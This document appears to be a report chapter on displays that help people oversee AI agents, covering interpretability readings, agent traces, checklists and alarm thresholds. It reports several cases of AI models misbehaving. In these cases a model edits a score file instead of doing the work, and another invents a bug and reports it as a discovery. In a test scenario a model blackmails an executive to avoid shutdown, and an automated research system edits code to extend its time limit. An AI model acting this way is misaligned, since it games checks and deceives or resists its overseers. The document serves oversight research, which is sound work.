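A learned system can get the right answers for a bad reason. A model might recognise children's X-rays by a hospital's tag in the corner, which would work until another hospital used the model. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether several kinds of explanation reveal such false cues in models trained to depend on them. It counts a model as dependent if adding the cue to other pictures switches the model's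 answer more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound if this happens less than 10 percent of the time.

Importance maps coloured the tag in a tagged picture whether or not the model depended on it. For sound models, which did not depend on the tag, the maps scored between 0.41 and 0.81 for similarity to a map that coloured only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. An overseer could easily conclude that a sound model relied on the tag. When the pictures had no tag, the maps gave little sign that a model depended on one. Importance maps and scores for chosen concepts were both poor at revealing dependence on a blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it specifically.

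The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a model that identified dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a model before. The table gives the median ratings for a model that depended on a false cue:

| What people saw | Without a warning about false cues | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Importance map | 3 | 3 |
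| Scores for chosen concepts, a relative of probes | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were warned and saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the user doesn't know what to look for, which is slightly harsher than the median ratings suggest. Among people who had no warning, those who saw an importance map or concept scores gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 and a sound one a 4. Those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The explanations seem to have made people a little more doubtful of the faulty model, but not enough to stop it from being used.

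*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and proposes another way to score explanation methods, which suggests that some may be effective for unknown cues. This score evaluates only the explanations, so it can't show whether people would notice the cue. The disagreement matters because an overseer usually doesn't know which false cue to expect.

### Newer tools, and who has found faults with them

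All three experiments with people are several years old, and none involved a language model. Recent studies use better tools but seldom count the faults people find. The five students who tried SAEfarer explored the news model for 30 minutes and then gave their opinions. *ConceptViz* recruited 12 computer science students to evaluate how well its parts helped them understand features. *CafGa* (2025), a tool for displaying the importance of parts of a text, had four experts choose the most helpful explanations. The user study in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) used only subjective ratings and short sessions. Good ratings may not show that a display helps people find faults, since Kaur's data scientists would probably have rated their charts well too.

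A 2025 study by Marks and colleagues is closer to the overseer's problem. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. This shows that people can find a hidden fault when their tools include internal readings, but not how much those readings helped.

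*AuditBench* (2026) compared tools more systematically on 56 language models with hidden behaviours, with an AI agent as the investigator. Tools that read the model's internal state sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only queried the model from outside. Some tools that performed well alone did not help the agent. The same could happen with a human overseer, so accuracy in isolation is not enough to justify including a tool on the display.

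### A list of words the model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce a reading that looks much easier to understand. Their Jacobian lens turns activations into a ranked list of words. It works in three steps:

1. For each layer $\ell$, software calculates how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at one token would alter the final layer's activations at that token and every later one.
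2. It averages these effects over token positions and 1,000 different texts, which gives one table of numbers per layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

3. To read new activations, it multiplies them by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's usual last step, which converts activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

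The top-ranked words are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later. The researchers display them in a grid with a column for each token of the text, a row for each layer and the top word in each cell. A user can also pin a word and follow its rank.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models. In one, the model was told to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens listed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", although neither word appeared in the copied sentence. In another, the model had chosen a sport without naming it, and "Soccer" was high on the lens's list. Replacing that part of the activations with the part corresponding to "Rugby" made the model name rugby. The swap gives stronger evidence than a probe does, because it shows that the model was using what the lens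 had found.

The paper also applies the lens to misbehaviour. In one audit, a newer model, Opus 4.6, was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it typed the false figures, "manipulation" appeared in the lens. In the model that Marks and colleagues had trained, "reward" and "bias" appeared even on unrelated requests, such as a simple multiplication. These words matched the model's hidden aim of pleasing the software that scored its answers, and neither appeared in a version without that training.

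In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. As the model read the material, a readout of its internal activity showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it did in 13 of 180 after the researchers suppressed the activity behind those words. Its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising a test, and an overseer who saw only its actions could not have known this.

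These cases show that the lens can reveal something real about a model, but they don't measure how well an overseer would do with it. The researchers knew what had gone wrong in each audit, so they could look for relevant words at the right moment. An overseer would have to search thousands of tokens across many layers, in runs that are mostly harmless. Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens in an automated auditing system, but that test doesn't give a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for people.

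The words are also ambiguous. "Fake" appeared both when Opus 4.6 was about to invent a software bug and report it as a discovery, and when Opus 4.5 correctly identified planted instructions in its search results. An alarm set to detect the word would have gone off for both the deception and the successful defence. Telling a model not to think about something can also make it appear on the list.

Gurnee and colleagues report other limits. The lens can show only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" (the planting of instructions in text that a model reads) appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how words relate to each other, some of its lists make no sense, and its output for the first third of the layers is mostly noise. A well-practised misbehaviour might not appear. Anthropic says the activity the lens reads is not involved in most of what the model does, such as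 recalling simple facts. A list with nothing suspicious in it is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

The method does not require access to Anthropic's models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* aims to reproduce a small example on an open model, so other researchers could test the lens with overseers.

### Live display or later investigation

A live display should include a reading of the model's internal state if it helps the overseer catch problems that the other measurements miss, and catch them soon enough to act. Designers have to establish this using runs where they already know whether the fault occurred. These runs should include harmless cases that resemble the fault, such as an agent that edits a test because the user asked it to.

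Probe scores are the most plausible candidates for display because they take little compute, cover one concept at a time and fit on a line with a normal range. A few words from the Jacobian lens could work the same way, since they need only one extra multiplication per layer. The display should put either reading next to the action it refers to and word it cautiously, as in "activity resembles past test tampering: compare the changed lines". The overseer can then look at the test file, which is better evidence than the score. The display should never show a low score as a green light.

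Importance maps, feature pages and influence graphs are better suited to investigation than to live monitoring, because they take time to read and are most useful to someone with a specific suspicion. If an investigator suspects that an X-ray model relies on a hospital tag, they can examine tagged pictures, remove the tag and see whether the answer changes. They can also suppress a feature and run the model again, which tests whether the feature's name fits and whether it affects the answer. An overseer can't do this while an agent is waiting to make a payment, but when a run looks suspicious, the system can save the activations, or enough information to recompute them, for later investigation.

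Both uses require access to the model's activations, which customers who use a model through a company's service may not have. A probe trained on one version of a model may also give meaningless scores on the next, because the same activation values no longer represent the same things. Engineers therefore have to retest the probe after an update before displaying its scores again.

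## Presenting the action log of an AI agent

When a reading of a model's internal state looks suspicious, the overseer needs to see what the agent was doing at the time. The action log lists, in time order, each action the agent took and the result it returned. Researchers usually call the log of a single run a trace. Recording every action is fairly easy, but it is much harder to present a long log so that someone who reads only a little of it finds the line that matters.

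### What a trace contains

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, define a trace as a sequence of events, each with five parts:

$$e_i = (a_i, s_i, o_i, t_i, r_i).$$

Here $a_i$ is the action, $s_i$ the state of the run at that step, $o_i$ the output, $t_i$ the time and $r_i$ the resulting state. When the pricing agent corrects the discount, for example, the action is an edit to one file, the output is the tool's message that it saved the file, and the two states are the file's old and new contents. The definition comes from VibeTrace, a display for agents that write software. It sorts actions into 12 types, such as reading, searching, writing and running a command.

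Most traces also contain text written by the agent, including its plan, its reasons, summaries of groups of steps and a closing answer. Many displays put these self-reports in the same column as tool outputs and screenshots, which makes it easy to confuse the agent's claims with records of what happened. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who questioned the reliability of the agents' summaries and preferred displays based on observable actions.

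### When people read traces

Most of those users reviewed a run after it had finished, and some also followed the steps of ambiguous or risky tasks. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, found a similar habit during fieldwork for the research organisation Data & Society at a computational biology laboratory whose staff test how well agents do ordinary research tasks. The staff run the agents under preset conditions and then examine the outputs, traces, logs and failures, rather than watching continuously. Closer review sometimes reveals that an agent reached a plausible result through a shortcut or misaligned data. Because these staff evaluate agents as their job, they presumably read traces more carefully than most people do.

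People who do watch often get little from it. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* reports interviews with 12 people who use agents every day. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one of them stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But they mostly described the traces as illegible, and one person regularly failed to notice that a run had ended.

A trace display has to suit someone who returns to a finished run and starts from its result, and it has to give that person a reason to look further. Passi and Singh recount how Sakana AI, a software company, tested an automated research system with a time limit on its experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making them faster. A person reviewing the run would need a record of the edit to notice this, because the results alone would not show it.

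### Four ways to show the same run

A display can show the same trace in several forms. Suppose a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, plans to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. They ask an agent how much they would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

| Form | What the overseer sees | What it makes easy | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological list | Every search, click and page in order, often with screenshots | Finding the details of a particular action | One guessed price among dozens of routine steps |
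| Tree or flowchart | Boxes such as "find ticket prices" and "calculate saving", joined by arrows | Following the plan and seeing where it branched | Whether the agent found the prices or guessed them |
| Summary with citations | A paragraph that explains the answer, with links to the pages behind it | Checking a statement against its source | Pages the agent never opened |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | Items such as "child's ticket price found" and "assumes the family lives outside Washington State", each linked to evidence | Comparing the result with the request | Requirements that nobody listed, and the order of events |

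Displays can combine these forms. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface with four views of the same run: a feed that separates reasoning from actions, a timeline of how long each part took, a technical log, and a list of the commands the agent ran.

### The shopping cart and the aquarium

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check an agent's work, each with 12 participants. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. The agent operated a web browser through Magentic-UI, an interface that lists the plan, each action and summaries of groups of actions next to screenshots.

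In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. The table counts the attempts that ran to completion:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every appetizer with tuna on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out the saving from aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

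In the one failure with the pizza order, the log was wrong. The participant had asked for a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have helped. The participant needed to see the number of items in the cart next to the agent's claim.

With the recipes, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the examples in the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was probably good enough.

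In the aquarium task, the agent went wrong most often because it couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. This happened to six participants, and the three who noticed still didn't get the right answer. Only two participants realised that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, which matters because residents pay a different price. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

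A guessed price can do more damage than its size suggests. If the two-year-old gets in free, the saving is

$$S = 4(2a + c) - p,$$

where $a$ is the price of an adult's ticket, $c$ the price of the older child's ticket and $p$ the total price of the passes. Every dollar of error in $c$ changes the answer by 4 dollars. If the agent guesses 20 dollars and the real price is 30, the saving is wrong by 40 dollars, although the log contains only one doubtful line.

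Even with the right ticket prices, the answer would depend on choices the request left open, because the aquarium charged different prices on different days. The three participants who noticed this differed on whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. A display can show which price the agent used, even though it can't determine which one the user would want.

### Comparing a flowchart, citations and a checklist

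Participants in the first study found the full trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter forms. Eight of its 12 participants had also taken part in the first. The researchers manually converted each finished run into a flowchart, a summary with citations or a checklist. Clicking on part of a summary opened the relevant screenshots with the important passages highlighted, and the full trace remained available. With each form, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one.

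| Form | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Summary with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The figures for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so the checklist led the flowchart by six judgements. Each form also had its own tasks, and the mistakes in the checklist tasks may have been easier to spot. The scoring was also slightly uneven. Participants could answer that there was not enough information, and this counted as correct for both wrong answers shown with citations but for only one of the two shown with each of the other forms.

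When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. A flowchart encourages this mistake, because the box "find ticket prices" looks equally sensible whether the agent found the prices or invented one. A checklist directs attention to the outcome, which may be why people caught more errors with it.

Some participants couldn't tell how the checklist's items fitted into the run, and they returned to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. The checklist was the most popular form on average, narrowly ahead of the citations. But when eight of the participants ranked all the displays by how well they would support checking, the full trace came first because of its detail.

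### The controlled test

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited 12 new participants and linked the checklist to the full trace. Clicking a requirement scrolled the trace to the supporting text and screenshot. A green check mark meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant the requirement's status was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it.

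Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with an ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. This time the researchers balanced the tasks between the displays. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

The researchers measured each difference as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{checklist}} - \bar{x}_{\text{trace}}}{s},$$

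where $\bar{x}$ is the average with each display and $s$ is the standard deviation. A small correction adjusts for the size of the sample.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | Trace with checklist | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7, when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

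Participants made only two more correct judgements out of 48 with the checklist than with the ordinary trace. The published percentages and average confidence scores imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain came from fewer false alarms, as participants rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the checklist. With so few wrong answers, though, chance could easily hide a real difference of 20 percentage points in the share caught, in either direction.

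The other two results are also tentative. The interval for time includes zero, so the checklist may not have made people faster. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. These calculations also appear to treat all the judgements as independent, although they came from the same 12 people, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life. If people rely more on the display in ordinary use, its effects could be larger, whether good or bad.

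### Why check marks can create false confidence

The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded in its trace that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark. The mark looked like the result of an inspection but reflected only the agent's self-report, much as the light at Three Mile Island showed only that a command had been sent.

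Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the conspicuous green marks may have made people more confident in wrong answers. The experiment did not test the marks separately, because the checklist display also added highlights, links and explanations. One participant distrusted the marks because they made the agent seem 100 percent confident. Another accepted the result because, they said, the requirements, assumptions and steps all made sense.

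A safer display would distinguish between different kinds of support:

- "Confirmed" means that a separate program compared the claim with its source, such as the number of items in the cart.
- "Agent reports" means that only the agent's account supports the claim.
- "Not found" means that the agent looked for the information without success.
- "Contradicted" means that some evidence conflicts with the claim.

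Only the first should have a check mark. The display should also avoid totals such as "6 of 6 requirements met", because a total hides the differences between the requirements. These labels follow from the argument about where values come from, but nobody seems to have tested whether they reduce false confidence.

The researchers filled in the checklist by hand, but a real display would need software to do it. AgentGUI includes a second language model that breaks the task into criteria, gathers evidence from the trace and the files, and judges each criterion. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 15 data-gathering jobs using four small models. One audit, followed by another attempt by the agent, raised one model's completion rate from 44 to 78 percent and the others' by 6 to 16 percentage points. But the scoring program only checked whether the required files existed, so the test shows that an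 automatic audit can detect missing work but provides little evidence about whether it can detect incorrect work.

### Understanding the trace and judging the result

Two other studies found much clearer benefits from redesigned traces. VibeTrace draws a run as a flowchart with an icon for each action. The size and opacity of each icon show how long the action took and how much text the model processed, and failed actions are red. Yan and colleagues gave 20 people 10 traces from real coding sessions, with one multiple-choice question about each. Each person saw five traces in VibeTrace and five in the ordinary text log of OpenCode, the coding agent VibeTrace is built on.

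| Display | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| VibeTrace | 95% | 44 seconds |
| Ordinary log | 76% | 100 seconds |

Both differences were statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues found a similar result for AgentGUI when eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, how long it took and what files it produced. With AgentGUI, they took 90 seconds per question, compared with 145 with the agent's standard dashboard ($p = 0.023$), and 93 percent of their answers were correct, compared with 80 percent ($p = 0.031$). A low score of 50 percent with the standard dashboard contributed to the difference in accuracy. The quiz told people where to find the information, so it didn't test whether they would think to look there.

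These results seem to conflict with the controlled test of the checklist, where accuracy hardly changed. A likely explanation is that the researchers asked different questions. In the VibeTrace study, the questions were about the steps the agent took, where an error occurred or what caused it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked whether the agent's final answer was right.

In the shopping cart example, the agent reported adding three items, but the cart held two. If a multiple-choice question asked how many items the agent reported adding, "three" would still be correct, and a clearer trace would help people find that answer faster. People who are asked where an error occurred also learn that there was one, whereas an overseer first has to suspect that something is wrong.

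The participants' behaviour in the checklist study fits this explanation. They often checked things that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. But some errors were visible in the trace. In the earlier comparison of summaries, some participants missed evidence on screenshots they hadn't opened, and a better display of the trace should help with that.

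There are other possible explanations:

- VibeTrace competed with a plain text log in a terminal, which was probably easier to beat than Magentic-UI's trace with its summaries and screenshots.
- The tasks differed. Programming produces explicit error messages, whereas a web page with an outdated price looks normal.
- The checklist study was too small to exclude a large benefit. In percentage points, its interval for accuracy runs from a loss of about 12 to a gain of about 22, which includes VibeTrace's gain of 19.

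No experiment has separated these explanations. Researchers could do so by showing people the same traces in two displays, then asking them about the trace and whether the result is correct. If one display improved answers about the trace but not judgements of the result, that would directly support the explanation. For now, the VibeTrace and AgentGUI results are good evidence that a visual trace helps people investigate a run, but weak evidence that it helps them notice a wrong result.

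### Showing assumptions and unsuccessful searches

A trace normally lists what the agent did, but several wrong answers in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues resulted from things it had not done. The agent reported that there were no suitable gyms near a park in New York, although there were three. It found no paintball centre near a karting track in Cologne and no film that met a set of conditions, although one existed in each case. When an agent reports that nothing exists, it may simply have stopped searching too soon.

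The overseer therefore needs to know how the agent searched. "No gyms found" is weak evidence if the agent read one page of results and stronger evidence if it checked every gym on a complete list. A useful record gives the search terms, the sites the agent opened, how much of each page it viewed and why it stopped. Browser software can measure most of this without relying on the agent. For the tuna recipes, a note that the agent had not scrolled below the appetizer heading would have shown that the search was incomplete.

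Participants wanted to know what the agent had failed to find or had ignored. One said that the checklist was the only form that showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two suggested unjustified confidence. Another pointed out that citations take readers only to sources the agent used, so readers can't compare them with sources it ignored. The display could list relevant sources that appeared in the agent's search results but were not opened, such as the aquarium's official site. It can't list sources that were missing from those results.

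The other common gap is the agent's assumptions. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* tests a side panel called Sidecar that shows these assumptions while the agent is working. One kind of card in the panel names a decision the user's request did not specify, such as the formula an agent chose for the number of dishes at a shared meal, and links it to the relevant code. Sixteen people used agents to make videos or small web programs, once with the panel and once without.

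Six participants said the panel helped them discover unwanted decisions before the run ended. People also spent less of their waiting time on other browser tabs (13 percent compared with 35 percent). But their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. The researchers did not plant errors or count how many errors people caught, so the study shows that cards can make people aware of assumptions, but it does not show that they improve detection overall.

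The cards also have to suit the reader. A designer without a programming background considered decisions about an algorithm irrelevant. She wanted to leave those to the agent and would rather have known where it got the fonts and spacing.

Listing every small decision would recreate the long trace. For a calculation, software can rank the assumptions by how much they affect the answer. In the aquarium example, an error of 10 dollars in the adult price would change the answer by 80 dollars, twice as much as the same error in the child's price, because there are two adults. Residence in Washington State should also be near the top if it changes every ticket price, while the choice of search engine can go at the bottom. Most tasks don't have such a simple formula, so the designer has to order the assumptions by judgement, for instance by putting anything that involves money, deletion or other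 people first.

### Errors that the agent has already corrected

A trace may contain many errors that no longer matter. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 traces of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52 percent, without outside help. The median recovery took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, but the slowest took 78.

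In one web task, an agent typed the code for Seattle into the browser's address bar instead of the box for the departure airport. It recognised the problem at the next step and was back on the airline's site three steps later. A display that kept this error in bright red would draw attention away from errors the agent had not corrected.

The display should therefore mark each error as open or resolved, and show the observation that confirms the fix. An agent's statement that it has fixed the problem isn't enough to mark the error resolved. In the flight search, the error is resolved when "Seattle" appears in the departure box. Resolved errors can shrink to a small mark, but they should remain in the log in case the agent's correction caused another problem.

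An example from Yan and colleagues shows why the distinction is useful. A user saw three red errors in a run that was supposed to produce a web page comparing two techniques. The first came from a temporary limit on searches, and later searches worked. The other two occurred because the agent lacked the tool to write files, and it never produced the page. Because all three errors were marked in the same colour, the user had to open each one to find out which still mattered.

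An open error is only a rough guide to whether the task failed. Duan and colleagues compared completion rates for runs that contained errors:

| Errors in the run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Agent recovered from all | 60.0% |
| Agent recovered from some | 18.0% |
| Agent recovered from none | 20.6% |

The agent still completed about a fifth of the tasks that had an open error, and it failed 40 percent of those in which it had corrected every error the researchers found. Recovery and completion may both be more likely on easy tasks, so these figures don't show that recovery caused success. A display that reports "no open errors" should not imply that the result is correct.

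Errors are also harder to find in live use. The researchers used two language models to propose errors in completed traces, and three people checked them. Ordinary software can detect a failed command immediately, but not a guessed price or a misunderstood request. The display should therefore show which kinds of errors it counts, as in "2 commands failed, 1 unresolved".

### A log entry that can be checked

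These findings suggest what an entry should contain. It should cover one meaningful step, which may include several clicks, and keep the agent's claims apart from other evidence. For the aquarium's missing price, an entry could look like this:

| Part of the entry | What the overseer reads | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Looked for the price of a ticket for a five-year-old | Agent's description, linked to the browser's record |
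| Evidence | Screenshot of the ticket page at 14:06, showing an adult price of $40 | Browser |
| Assumption made | Child's ticket costs $20; each dollar of error changes the answer by $4 | Agent's report, with the effect calculated by software |
| Searched for and not found | Child's price; opened two pages and did not choose a visit date | Browser's record of pages and clicks |
| Status | Open: no source confirms the price | Comparison of the assumption with the evidence |
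| Raw record | Actions 31 to 38 | Link to the complete log |

For the shopping cart, the action would be "Agent reports adding 3 items" and the evidence would be "Cart page shows 2 items". The status would be "Contradicted", so the overseer could see the problem without reading further.

The entry should link to the agent's full reasoning instead of including it, so that someone who suspects a problem can still search it. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* cites a finding by Fernandes and colleagues that long reasoning traces can impair people's performance and their sense of how well they are doing. Only a plan to do something outside the task needs to appear in the entry, next to the action that followed.

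Routine steps need much less detail. If an agent opens 30 pages without finding anything unexpected, one line such as "read 30 pages" with a link is enough. The software should give a step its own entry if the step changes something outside the agent's workspace, rests on an assumption, is an unsuccessful search or produces a result that conflicts with other evidence.

### One screen for a finished run

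An overseer who returns to a finished run should be able to see its weakest points without scrolling. The following layout does this for the aquarium task, with invented prices of $40 for an adult's ticket and $270 for the passes:

| Position on the screen | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The original request, the agent's answer and the main reason for doubt | "Agent's answer: saves $130. Depends on one estimated price." |
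| Left, upper half | Requirements, with contradicted and missing items first | "Child's ticket price: not found" above "Price of passes: confirmed" |
| Left, lower half | Assumptions, ordered by their effect on the answer | "Child's ticket costs $20", "Family lives outside Washington State" |
| Right | Evidence for the selected item, with the relevant part highlighted | Screenshot of the ticket page and a link to the website |
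| Bottom | A strip of all actions in order, with open errors marked | Actions 31 to 38 highlighted |

Selecting an item on the left should show its evidence on the right and highlight the matching actions at the bottom. Participants in the controlled test valued such links, and people in the earlier comparison of summaries struggled when a checklist was separate from the run. The layout leaves out the short summary of the process because most participants in the controlled test ignored it, and several found the tested display crowded and hard to learn.

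Missing or contradicted items should come first, because otherwise the overseer would see a series of reassuring results before reaching the missing price. The display can collapse ten confirmed items into one line that the overseer can expand, but it should always keep missing or contradicted items visible.

The user should also be able to correct an assumption directly. If the family lives in Washington State, the user could change that item and have the software repeat only the steps that depend on it. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for this, and VibeTrace lets people restart a run from an earlier action while keeping the work before it. A designer would still need to test the complete layout, because the studies covered only some of its parts.

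The raw record must be stored where the agent can't change it and must include copies of the pages and files the agent used. A link to the live website allows a fresh check but can't replace the copy. If an aquarium's prices vary from day to day, for example, someone who opens the link a week later may find a different price and be unable to tell whether the agent made a mistake.

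## Directing attention across many signals and many systems

An overseer of hundreds of runs can't open every log, so software has to pick out the actions worth checking. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions in a day, and 10 of them are harmful. A detector flags 95 percent of the harmful actions and 1 percent of the harmless ones. On average, it will flag 9.5 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 8.7 percent of its alarms will be real.

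### How the threshold and the base rate change the alarms

The share of alarms that are real is called the detector's precision. If $p$ is the base rate, $h$ the share of harmful actions that the detector flags and $f$ the share of harmless actions that it flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p h}{p h + (1-p) f}.$$

Most detectors score each action and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the designer. The table shows the effect of moving the threshold, and then of changing the number of harmful actions. The loose and strict rows assume that the scores of harmful and harmless actions follow two bell curves of equal width.

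| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Threshold | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Loose | 9.9 | 500 | 2% |
| 10 | Original | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | Strict | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| 100 | Original | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1 | Original | 0.95 | 100 | 1% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the original one adds about 65 false alarms for each extra harmful action caught. Moving from the original to the loose threshold adds about 1,000 for each. Catching the deletion of a customer database might justify 1,000 checks, but catching a badly named file doesn't justify 65, so it makes sense to set separate thresholds for different kinds of harm.

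The base rate matters just as much, as it did for the probe that scored test tampering. If half the actions in a collection were harmful, 99 percent of this detector's alarms would be real.

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, 109 alarms take about nine hours. An overseer with other work will skip some of them, which is understandable when more than nine in ten are false. One who checks a random third of the alarms finds about 3 of the 10 harmful actions, even though the detector flagged 9 or 10.

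A second, slower detector can reduce the overseer's load by checking only the actions the first one flagged. If it keeps 95 percent of the real alarms and 10 percent of the false ones, the overseer gets 19 alarms, of which 9 are real. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes, and detectors built on the same language model may well be wrong about the same actions.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

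Alarms can also overwhelm people when the danger is real. On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Over the next few hours, flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The liquid reached the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and a pipe there broke. The escaping liquid and vapour exploded.

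Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), found that the two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can read, understand and act on alarms at that speed. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also notes that the control panel graphics did not give the necessary overviews of the process.

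These two failings made each other worse. An operator who can't keep up with individual alarms needs a picture of the whole process, and the operators at Milford Haven had none. A mass balance for the vessel could have shown liquid going in and none coming out, if it used measured flows rather than the valve's supposed position. HSE also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, so better displays might not have prevented the explosion.

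### Targets for alarm rates

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association's publication 191 (EEMUA 191) and the International Society of Automation's standard ISA-18.2 have shaped practice in the process industries. The Institution of Chemical Engineers draws on EEMUA's guidance and the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 for its definitions. It defines an alarm as an indication of a problem that requires the operator to act. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than 10 in 10 minutes, and it ends when the rate drops below 5 in 10 minutes.

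The control-system manufacturer Emerson gives typical targets for one operator, along with limits beyond which the plant should do something about its alarms:

| Measure | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Average alarms per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
| Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
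| Most alarms in any 10-minute period | 10 or fewer | Over 10 |

According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, companies base such targets on EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682, often copying the figures directly. Designers should still check them against the current editions.

The targets reflect the work that follows each alarm. An operator has to detect it, investigate, decide what to do, act and then check whether the action worked. According to *Chemical Engineering*, one alarm every 10 minutes, or about 150 a day, is generally manageable alongside other duties, but higher rates begin to cause problems. Its *Facts at your Fingertips* says that operators might cope with 10 simple alarms in 10 minutes for a short time, but will probably miss or ignore some alarms at excessive rates.

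Averages can conceal a flood of alarms. If the 275 alarms at Milford Haven had been the only ones that day, the refinery would have met the daily target of 288. Those alarms would have filled two or three 10-minute periods, well under 1 percent of a month. In a monthly report, only the limit on the worst 10 minutes would have revealed the flood.

The targets also don't measure precision. The detector in the first example raises 109 alarms a day, well within the daily target, but about 100 of them require no action and so should not be alarms by IChemE's definition.

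### Reducing alarms without hiding problems

A plant with too many alarms should first fix the ones that go off most often, because a few faulty or badly set alarms often produce much of the total. If 3 alarms account for 400 of the 600 activations an operator receives each day, fixing those three reduces the total more than reviewing hundreds of others.

Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* lists several other methods, including grouping, suppression and short delays. Each can hide something:

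| Method | Example | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Delete an alarm that never requires action | A rare case in which the alarm would have mattered |
| Deadband | An alarm for a level above 2.0 metres clears only below 1.9, so small ripples don't repeat it | A real second rise that starts between the two levels |
| Delay | Raise an alarm only if the pressure stays high for five seconds | A short but damaging peak |
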